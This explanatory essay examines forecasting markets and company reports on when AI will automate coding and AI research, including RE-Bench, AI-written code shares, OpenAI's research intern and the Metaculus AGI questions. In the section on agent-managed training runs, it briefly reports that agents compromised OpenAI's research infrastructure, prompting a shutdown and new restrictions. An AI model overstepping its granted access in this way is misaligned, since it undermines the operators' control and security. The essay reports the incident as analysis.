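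The Metaculus pages for two related questions also show this forecast: *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) in September 2025 and *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025) in October.

| Copy | Forecasters | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13 | 31 March 2027 | 4 September 2026 to 22 October 2027 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 8 December 2027 | 30 April 2027 to 10 February 2029 |
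| October 2025 | 50 | 30 July 2027 | 28 October 2026 to 17 September 2028 |
| June 2026 | 64 | 16 October 2027 | – |

The median date moved eight months later between August and September, while the number of forecasters tripled. By October it had moved more than four months earlier again. New forecasters probably explain more of these shifts than news about AI. The first and last rows are more informative. The median date was 19 months away in August 2025 and still 16 months away in June 2026.

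An earlier group had been more optimistic. In February 2025, ten forecasters on the question about the best RE-Bench score had a median of 1.45 for the end of that year, just below the score that the later group didn't expect until 2027. That question covered the seven original tasks, and its title doesn't include the 8-to-32-hour range. This difference might account for part of the gap, but the group of ten may also have been too optimistic.

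Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* uses the lower threshold of 1.27 and takes the score from a website called AI Digest. The AI may use tools and make repeated attempts as long as it gets no systematic advantage over the human testers, such as automatic marking of several answers when people had no such help. In October 2025 the price was 45% for "before 2026" and 66% for "before 2027". The median therefore fell in 2026, around the end of March if the 21 percentage points added over that year are spread evenly.

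A RE-Bench score measures much less than the title suggests. The AI is given the problem and the standard for a better answer, so it could beat every human tester without being able to tell whether an experiment was worth running.

### An AI as a named author

The tournament also includes a question that relies on the field's leading conferences to judge finished research. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, with a deadline of the end of 2027. In June 2026 the community prediction was 63%, from 118 forecasters. Reviewers at these conferences accept or reject thousands of papers every year and have no stake in a forecasting question, so they are in some ways a better panel than a market creator could recruit.

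But peer review doesn't establish who did the work. The rules of Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), a market on the same event with a deadline two years earlier, required the paper to list an AI as an author. Preprints, which researchers post online before review, didn't count. Under such a rule, a paper that an agent produced from start to finish wouldn't qualify if it listed only its human supervisor, while a paper written entirely by people would qualify if they listed a chatbot as a co-author. If the conferences refused to accept AI authors, the answer would remain No however good the research was.

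Toews called the acceptance of a paper written entirely by an AI agent the most meaningful milestone for 2025. He expected reviewers to learn only afterwards that an AI had written it, because they don't see names. He cited the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana designed to go from an idea to a written paper and to review its own work. The paper he described would meet the spirit of the Metaculus title, but might not meet Kalshi's rule unless somebody added the AI to the published list of authors.

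Kalshi's market resolved No after $30,382 of trading. This is very weak evidence about what AI could do, because the market opened on 17 June 2025, after the submission deadlines for all three of that year's conferences. A Yes was possible only if somebody had already submitted a suitable paper. The Metaculus question has a similar unstated deadline. If NeurIPS keeps to its usual calendar, a paper will have to be submitted by about May 2027 to appear there before 2028.

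Forecasters expect AI-written papers to take even longer to reach top journals. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* covers the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago rankings. Between January 2025 and June 2026, its median moved from 29 June 2029 to 12 November 2027, and its upper quartile from 2034 to 2030. Only one person joined the 22 existing forecasters in that time, so unlike the early movement on RE-Bench, this change can't come mainly from new forecasters. Some of the original group must have changed their minds, or their old forecasts must have lapsed. The answer also depends on what "AI-written" means, since an AI can write every sentence of a paper about experiments that people designed and ran.

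### Agents on unpublished research questions

An experiment from July 2026 shows how much these definitions matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

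Vluzko could reasonably count this as evidence for a Yes on the intern market, where the tasks are mostly engineering and a person chooses the question. It is also evidence against an AI being better than the average researcher, but it isn't decisive, because nobody knows how often the same judges would have rejected an average researcher's attempt. The judges had also spent months on these questions and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewers know less about the details and might accept a paper that the people who did the original work would reject.

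The three judges in the $1,000 bet might never see such a case, because an agent could fully meet their test of independence and still produce results too weak for the top 20. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often agents fail, because it included only two research questions. An agent that succeeded half the time would have a 25% chance of failing on both.

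## Questions settled by what AI companies report

Some forecasting questions depend on figures and announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can watch their agents attempt far more research problems than the two in Kirgis's experiment. Only the companies see this work, and they decide what to count and whether and when to publish it.

### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. A day later, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed, saying that AI could write more like 20–30% (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

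The two numbers are hard to compare because Krishna gave no date, and Amodei gave dates but didn't say whose code he meant or whether he was counting lines, finished programs or something else. Anyone writing a forecasting question based on Amodei's prediction would have had to specify both, and those choices could have determined how the question resolved.

If he meant all code everywhere, the six-month version of the prediction almost certainly failed. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of production code (code that runs real products). A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but Google reported a share of only 50% that autumn, and Google probably uses AI more than most employers of programmers.

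Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered a more charitable reading, that Amodei had meant Anthropic's own code. By October 2025, several articles had reported that AI wrote 90% of that code, based on a conversation between Amodei and Salesforce head Marc Benioff. The Redwood author doubted that the figure was right even for Anthropic. He wanted the company to publish a measured figure and its definition in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

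A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gave a more favorable verdict. It said AI was probably generating at least 90% of the lines of code written on 13 March 2026, and called Amodei's remarks too facile rather than simply wrong, but it based the 90% figure on impression rather than measurement. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites an independent estimate of 29% for Python functions in the United States, within Krishna's range. That estimate covers only one language in one country, and it probably describes an earlier period because such studies take months.

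### A market on 98%

Richard Branman, who also created the Manifold market on *AI 2027*'s coding prediction, created one with a higher threshold, on whether a major technology company other than Anthropic would report before 1 April 2026 that AI generated at least 98% of its code. The market's probability was 16% on 17 December 2025, according to a list of related markets on Manifold's *Google owns >20% of Anthropic by EOY 2026?*. In the June 2026 copy on Accrue, the market had closed at 4% with 59 traders, and Branman had not resolved it.

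A low price was reasonable because Google's 50% was far below 98%. But two months before the deadline, Nolan reported that leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all their code. A trader could have argued that this counted as OpenAI reporting 100%.

An engineer's account of his own work is weak evidence about his company's code, because AI may write a very different share of his code than of the company's. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, but an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70–90% of the code across the company.

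The word "reports" also means that the question could resolve No even if AI wrote 98% of a company's code, as long as the company didn't say so. So 4% was not an estimate of how likely it was that AI wrote nearly all the code at some large company.

### What the companies count

Google has used roughly the same measure since October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that more than a quarter of new code was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" (Al-Sibai, *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*). The figure reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code merged into its production codebase by May 2026 (PulseAugur, *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*).

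New code that engineers accept is nearly the same as code that they merge, since both exclude discarded drafts. But neither wording specifies the unit of measurement or how to count a draft that an engineer half rewrites.

Other companies' figures are less precise. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI wrote about 80% of the company's code, but added that it was hard to know what percentage AI hadn't written (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*). The 80% may therefore have been a guess. For the end of 2025, Meta set a goal that 55% of code changes in some divisions be "agent-assisted", a term that could cover anything from a whole program to one corrected line.

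MobileSyrup also reports that Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one division to write 75% of their code with AI in 2026. If all the engineers there write the same amount of code and the other 35% use no AI, the division would write about 49% of its code with AI (0.65 × 75%). Yet Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) described Meta as targeting levels similar to Google's.

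An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A team merges ten changes in a week. For one, an agent writes 9,000 lines to make old code work with a new version of a library. Engineers write the other nine by hand, 1,000 lines in all, and ask an agent to check each one for mistakes.

| Definition | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that AI wrote | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Changes that AI wrote | 1 of 10 | 10% |
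| Changes with some help from an agent | 10 of 10 | 100% |

For the same week, Amodei is right if the team counts lines, but even Krishna's 20–30% looks too high if it counts changes that AI wrote. The conversion job is also realistic. Google says agents and developers working together finished a complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. Jobs like this can produce a huge number of lines even if AI writes little of the code that takes thought.

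Changing definitions probably also explain why Anthropic's figures don't rise steadily. Press reports gave 90% in October 2025, the spokesperson gave 70–90% in January 2026, and the company reported over 80% in May. At about the same time, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said more than 90%, according to TechSpot. If these figures all measured the same thing, AI's share would have barely changed while the models improved a great deal. A market on whether Anthropic would report 90% by the middle of 2026 could have resolved either way, depending on whether its creator used Rao's figure or the one in the May report.

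A high share of AI-written code doesn't show how much work AI saves either. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff joking that the company's AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. They and Pichai could both be right, because AI can write most of the code and still frustrate the people who have to correct it. Anthropic's claim that each engineer's output had grown eightfold would be more useful, but it has the same weakness if output means merged code.

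### The automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (both quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met the September goal.

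FutureSearch's 43% forecast came a few weeks after the announcement. An AI system, not a crowd, produced it using a stricter description of the milestone.

| | OpenAI's definition | The stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| People's role | They direct the system | The system is "autonomous" |
| Work | Well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Research problems that the system takes on |
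| Result | Met, by OpenAI's measurements | 43% chance that the announcement qualifies |

FutureSearch made its forecast after the announcement was public, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about what "autonomous" requires, and the 43% is not the chance that OpenAI's account is true.

OpenAI's definition fits what Altman said in 2025, since he promised an assistant and human interns also work under direction. But by spring 2026, a Manifold market was describing the goal as an "autonomous research intern" that could carry out independent investigations lasting several days. Someone who bet on that description could fairly object if the market resolved Yes based on OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also published its definition in the same post where it declared success, whereas vluzko's market on intern-level engineering had listed its sample tasks two years earlier.

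The post does contain evidence. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. A researcher could reach 3.1 by running four agents at once for a little over six hours of a workday. But the figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends the afternoon on a dead end adds as much as one that spends it solving the problem.

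Spending figures have the same limitation. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Each researcher also ran more experiments, though OpenAI points out that they had much more computing power than in 2025.

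The success rates are better evidence of whether the system deserves to be called an intern. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person at most one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and open-ended research probably produces more of those than routine programming does.

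OpenAI divided its agents' output among six stages of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. The system in these figures does a lot of work that someone else has chosen and often needs help to finish it, so it could reasonably be called an intern, but not an autonomous one.

Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed account of automation inside a leading company. The intervention rate is more believable than a bare announcement because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But outsiders can't rerun the classifier or see which tasks it marked as successes.

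### A training run managed by an agent

Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* depends entirely on a company publishing a particular kind of statement. Between 1 April 2026 and 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind must publicly state that an AI agent started and managed a training run on its own. (A training run is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well.)

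The question's title and opening summary give the cost as more than $1 million, but the resolution criteria require more than $10 million. The mismatch may have arisen because a program wrote the question, using the paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026). If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $1 million pays for 10,000 chips for 40 hours, and $10 million pays for them for almost 17 days. Leaving an agent in charge for more than two weeks is much riskier than letting it run a job over a weekend.

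The criteria are otherwise careful about what "managed" means:

1. A person may approve the project at the outset.
2. The agent must choose at least one important setting itself, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. Launching a job that a person has already configured isn't enough.
3. It must be able to change settings or move computing power around during the run without anyone reviewing the change first.
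4. If the agent pauses the run because of a fault, it must be able to restart without asking.

All the money must go into one run, and only the rental value of the hardware counts.

Even if an agent did all of this, the market could still resolve No, because the company must also publish what happened, including the cost. Companies seldom reveal what a single run costs. According to the question's computer-generated rationale, a company might also keep quiet to avoid provoking regulators or appearing reckless. If the chance of such a run were 60%, a market probability of 31% would imply about even odds that the company would then describe it in enough detail.

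The price was 31% on 9 May 2026, but only two people had traded, betting a total of 21 mana. The program that generated the question had estimated the chance at 28%, so the price adds almost no information to that estimate.

It also predates OpenAI's discovery in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. Those restrictions make a long unsupervised run less likely for now, and they give a company that allowed such a run more reason not to publicize it.

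### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI's system cards describe an internal test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, made from 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model gets the relevant code and records and has to explain what went wrong, for example why a training run produced a worse model than expected. This is closer to a researcher's work than a programming contest is, because OpenAI's staff didn't know the answers when they first met the problems. The test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good research question.

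Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* takes its question from AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2026. In an undated snapshot of the market, which had 15 traders, prices implied a 31% chance of a score below 30%, a 37% chance of a score from 30% up to 50%, and a 30% chance of 50% or more (the total is 98% because of rounding). The median is just under 40%. If OpenAI still uses 20 problems, that is about eight correct answers, and each is worth five percentage points.

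The rules are meant to keep the comparison with people fair. As in Manifold's RE-Bench market, the AI can't have several answers marked automatically, so it gets one attempt at each problem. It may browse the web. Its computing power can't cost more than the wages of people doing equivalent work, and the rules set out how to calculate that limit.

Suppose the test had five problems, which would cost $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $10,000 and $20,000 in wages to solve, and the AI solved two of them.

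1. Two out of five is 40%, so the calculation takes the cheapest 40% of the problems. Those cost $1,000 + $2,000 = $3,000.
2. The dearest of these cost $2,000. The calculation adds that amount for each of the three problems that the AI failed to solve, or $6,000.
3. The AI's limit for the whole test is therefore $9,000.

The result is the same whichever two problems the AI solved, even the $10,000 and $20,000 ones. The rule is meant to give people and AI the same fixed budget per problem, without assuming that people can tell in advance which problems deserve more time.

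Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has the final say on how the question resolves. He can interpret the rules, but only OpenAI has the problems, so he can't rerun the test or check the marking. To apply the cost limit exactly, he would need OpenAI's estimates of how long its staff took. The rules also let him adjust or disqualify a score if the model had seen the answers during training. OpenAI's internal code and messages presumably contain the solutions, so this is a real risk, but the evidence would have to come from OpenAI.

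OpenAI can also change the set of problems, in which case the market uses the latest version that OpenAI officially reports. An easier set could raise the score without any improvement in AI. If OpenAI publishes no results for 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous, so the prices are forecasts of the score assuming OpenAI releases one.

Problems that never leave the company can't leak onto the web, as public benchmarks do, and other companies can't train their models on the answers. For a forecaster who trusts OpenAI's grading, results on these problems may be better evidence about AI research than any public coding test.

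### Reasons to announce and reasons to keep quiet

How far to trust a company's statement depends partly on what the company gains from it. OpenAI had set a public deadline for its research intern, so it had a motive to define the term generously and declare success on time. Google DeepMind has the opposite motive with its two "critical capability levels" for AI that automates or greatly speeds up machine-learning research, because reaching either is supposed to prompt stronger safeguards. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

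That number could be low because the AI won't be good enough, or because DeepMind will be slow to say that it is. But companies sometimes act before they have proof, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it put extra restrictions on its Astra model after only preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

A different problem for traders is that some employees know a company's next figure before it comes out. A real-money market in Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* bans anyone who holds material non-public information. The rule matters less there than in a market on a company's own figures, because the market resolves on scores from LiveBench, a public benchmark. An employee might know how good an unreleased model is, but wouldn't decide its score. The market's prices were 62% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 6% for Google.

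Some Kalshi markets depend only on what a company's executives say. Before Alphabet's second-quarter results in 2026, traders there gave a 79% chance that somebody would say "autonomous" on the earnings call, according to Benzinga's *Google Earnings Prediction Market Preview*. Anyone with a recording of the call can check whether the word was said. A market on a company's reported share of AI-written code is also close to a forecast of what an executive will say, because the market's creator can confirm that an executive gave a number but can't check the code.

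OpenAI believes the law should require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress in automating AI research. Such a law would make it harder for companies to stay silent, and forecasters could count on getting a figure. The law would still have to specify the definitions, because the team with ten changes could truthfully report 10%, 90% or 100%.

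## How these questions differ from questions about general AI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, one on the first "weakly general" system and one on the first "general" system. Each lists four tests and resolves to the date when a single system can pass all four. Only one of the eight tests involves programming, and neither question is about a job, but people often quote the forecast dates in arguments about when AI will take over programming or research.

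### The eight tests

Anthony (2020) opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. An early copy was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus). In it, Anthony wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to define precisely. He wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and thought his set a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question, on whether machines could match people in an adversarial test. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second question and its criteria.

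| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd problems | 90% average accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level APPS coding problems, first try |
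| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The test is "adversarial" if the judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. To solve a Winograd problem, the reader has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy.

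The weakly general question doesn't test programming. The general one uses problems from the middle difficulty level of APPS, a collection of coding problems. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* covers the easier introductory level from 2022 to 2025. Its first two results were 7.08% and 54.5%, and the median forecasts for the other two were 73.4% and 84.2%, so forecasters didn't expect a 90% score even on the easier problems by the end of that period.

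Metaculus has loosened both lists since it opened the questions. The SAT test originally limited the system's training data to fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped this limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked. The multiple-choice exam in the general question originally required at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, but a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes only the average. The exam has 57 subjects, so a system that scored 95% in 56 of them and 40% in the last would still average 94%. Manifold's copy still had the stricter wording in April 2026, although Manifold says its market will resolve by Metaculus's criteria.

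Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together.

A public demonstration can resolve either question. A confident, credible statement from the developers can too, though it has the same problems as any company's account of its own systems. If people dispute a claim about the weakly general question, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. A similar committee can resolve the general question without a demonstration or a company's statement. For both questions, the answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system, which may be long before the ruling.

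### The slowest test sets the date

Suppose AI first passes the multiple-choice exam in 2025, the coding test in 2026, the conversation test in 2029 and the model-car test in 2032. The general question can't resolve to a date before 2032, and this would be true even if AI had first passed the coding test in 2021 or 2031. It could resolve to a later date, because a single system has to pass all four tests.

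The same applies to probabilities. The chance that AI has passed all four tests by some date can't exceed the chance for the least likely one. These figures are invented:

| Test | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | 99% | 99% |
| Coding | 95% | 99% |
| Conversation | 60% | 85% |
| Model car | 40% | 70% |
| All four, if the tests are independent | 23% | 58% |
| All four, if any AI that builds the car can do the rest | 40% | 70% |

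The first joint figure is the product of the column, 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about 0.23. The tests aren't independent, since better AI helps with all of them, so a sensible forecast would fall between the last two rows. If a new model made the coding test certain to be passed by 2028, the independent figure would rise from 23% to 24%, and the other would stay at 40%. News about programming should therefore barely change the general-AI forecast, unless it also changes what forecasters expect on the other tests, for example because they think AI programmers will speed up robotics.

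A question that requires an AI to pass several tests can also have a later median date than a question about any one of those tests. If an AI had a 50% chance of passing each of four independent tests by the end of 2030, its chance of passing all four by then would be about 6%. It would need about an 84% chance on each test to have a 50% chance of passing all four.

In July 2025, for example, the median forecast on Metaculus's question about competition-level coding was April 2027. The general question's median the next month was July 2032, more than five years later. The coding question has a lower threshold (80%) than the APPS test but uses harder problems. It had only 140 forecasters, few of whom seemed to be paying attention, so the exact gap means little. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that forecasters didn't see programming as the slowest part of the general question. The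 model car task is more likely to be the slowest part, because it requires a robot with fine control of its hands as well as a good language model.

### Coding, research and general ability

A question about coding can resolve long before AI is general. Metaculus resolved its oldest coding question to a date in July 2021, probably because of Codex. Codex processed only text, so it couldn't have read images of SAT pages or played a video game from the screen. It would therefore have failed at least two of the four tests for weakly general AI.

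Questions about an AI researcher's entire job are much closer to questions about general AI. The creator of the Manifold market on AI that is better than the average researcher called it "basically equivalent" to asking when "text AGI / transformative AI" will arrive. The page doesn't define "text AGI", which presumably means general ability in work done through writing. The comparison makes sense because researchers read widely, plan work over months, criticise colleagues' ideas, write programs and explain results to people who disagree with them. An AI that could do all that could probably learn most office jobs. Metaculus's general question also requires an AI to assemble a model car, so the Manifold market could resolve Yes years earlier.

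Conversely, a system could pass all eight tests and still be a poor researcher, since none of them involves choosing a research question or deciding what a failed experiment means. The tests are also short compared with a research project. The longest, the video game, has a limit of 100 hours of play.

### How the general-AI forecasts moved

Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the median for the weakly general question as 2036 in February 2021. The median for the general question moved further. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had gone from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. The table shows figures from more recent copies of the questions.

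| Copy | Weakly general: median | Middle half | General: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 | – | – |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 | July 2032 | – |
| Anthony's question page, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 | 13 October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | November 2027 | – | – | – |
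| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | – |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | – | – |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | October 2032 | – |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later, so the expected wait grew by five months. Then, in three months, the weakly general median moved almost a year earlier and the general AI median moved nearly two years earlier.

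That doesn't require hundreds of people to have changed their minds, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. With about 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 forecasts have about half the total weight.

In October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was a date that had already passed, so forecasters gave slightly more than a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public. The forecast can include past dates because the question can resolve to an earlier date once somebody shows that an existing system passes. Companies have little commercial reason to test their newest model on a 1984 video game, so a system might meet the criteria for some time before anyone checks.

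Manifold's copy of the general question gave an expected year of 2036 in April 2026, about four years later than Metaculus's median the month before. Most of that gap could be because Manifold reports a mean instead of a median. If there were a 60% chance of general AI in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2060, the median would be 2030 but the mean would be 2042. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders.

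Another Metaculus question shows how much the general AI question depends on its particular tests. In October 2026, the median forecast for the time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weakly general AI median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. A year earlier, the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the general AI median. Taken literally, forecasters expected superintelligence before a system that could pass the general AI question's tests, which involve passing an exam, solving coding problems, holding a conversation and building a model car.

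Medians don't add up exactly like this, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. A forecaster could hold both views if they expected a brilliant AI that nobody had connected to a capable robot. More likely, the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### Comparing them with coding and research

Comparing these medians with those for coding and research gives a rough order of events. The autumn figures come from October to December 2025 and the later ones from March to July 2026.

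| Question | Median in autumn 2025 | Median in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 1.5 on RE-Bench | 30 July 2027 | 16 October 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 23 June 2028 |
| AI that programs programs that program AIs | 4 April 2028 | – |
| AI better than the average researcher (Manifold, estimated) | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | October 2032 |

The order is plausible, with a research-engineering benchmark first, an AI researcher later, and a system that also has robotic skills last. But the top four medians in the autumn column fall within fourteen months of each other, and a single question's middle half can span several years, so the order of those four could easily be wrong.

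The questions also drew very different numbers of forecasters. About 1,800 people had forecast on general AI, but only 64 on RE-Bench by June 2026 and 44 on Manifold's researcher market by March. The Manifold dates depend on an assumption about how traders spread their probability within a period. The general-AI medians moved suddenly between July and October 2026. Comparing an October figure for general AI with a June figure for coding would therefore be misleading, because forecasters on the coding question might have reacted to the same news.

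The gap in 2026 between the researcher market and general AI is harder to dismiss, with the general AI date more than three years later. This is consistent with the difference in criteria, since only the general question requires physical assembly. The general question's date is a poor guide to when AI will do research, because it could be years too late.

### Should forecasts target research directly?

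Greg_Colbourn called for halting AI development in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that general AI would automate AI research, that automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would be deadly. The commenter fergusq replied that the Metaculus tests have nothing to do with the ability to improve AI, so forecasts of when AI will pass them are little help in predicting when the dangerous part of this sequence would start. People worried about automated research should forecast it directly.

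Greg_Colbourn defended the general-AI questions by arguing that they require one system to pass several very different tests. Such a system could presumably do many other things, including AI research. Astral Codex Ten had argued more cautiously in 2021 that the weakly general tests are easier than fully matching human intelligence, but that succeeding "at so many unlike domains" would take impressive general ability.

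Fergusq answered that a company could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd problems and Montezuma's Revenge, and Greg_Colbourn accepted this in principle. The result would be a single network, with no separate component for the game, and could satisfy the "unified" clause. It might even be worse at other tasks than before. The limit of 100 hours of play wouldn't prevent this, because the company could first train the model on similar games.

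Fergusq is right about the wording of the weakly general question, whose criteria exclude separate systems stitched together but not special training. The argument is less convincing for the general question because of its two-hour adversarial conversation. Judges can raise any subject, including a research problem, and no company can train a model on every question they might think of. But as fergusq pointed out, the result can depend on what the judges know about the machine and the people taking part. Metaculus's administrators have to decide whether the test was well designed.

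Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* covers this disagreement. It resolves when the Metaculus question does, and it resolves No if the market's creator feels comfortable calling the qualifying system AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that the creator wouldn't. This is closer to an informal poll than a forecast, because only seven people had traded and they may wait years for a result.

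A direct question about research is also hard to write. Fergusq suggested requiring "significant and quantifiable breakthroughs" but acknowledged that defining them would take more work than most Metaculus questions get. A higher benchmark score is easy to measure, but experts could argue for years about the importance of a new explanation of why a training method works. The tests in the general-AI questions are arbitrary but explicit.

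Greg_Colbourn thought the most relevant milestone would be an AI that does research as well as the best people at AI companies, but feared that it would be too late to act by the time such a question resolved. This is a good reason not to wait for the resolution before making policy, but the question is still worth asking because the forecasts are useful while the outcome is uncertain. Questions about earlier stages, such as how often research agents need help, would resolve sooner and give forecasters some feedback.

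### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project takes the more direct approach, though its forecasts come from a few named people and a model instead of a crowd. It defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

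Several changes in the model contributed. The model relied on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. The lower target removes about 1.6 doublings, which alone would bring the date forward by about six months at a steady four months per doubling.

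His Automated Coder median was close to Metaculus's June median for weakly general AI, and Lifland's was about two years later. The agreement is mostly coincidence, since the weakly general question has no coding test. The group also keeps general ability separate, using the term "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" for an AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly any kind of intellectual work. One forecaster, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also treated the two milestones as different, expecting automated coding slightly sooner than Lifland did but expert-level general ability later.

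In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI doubles their speed, the speedup is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. The method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required speedup − 1) ÷ (current speedup − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. The gain (the speedup minus 1) has to grow nineteenfold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028.

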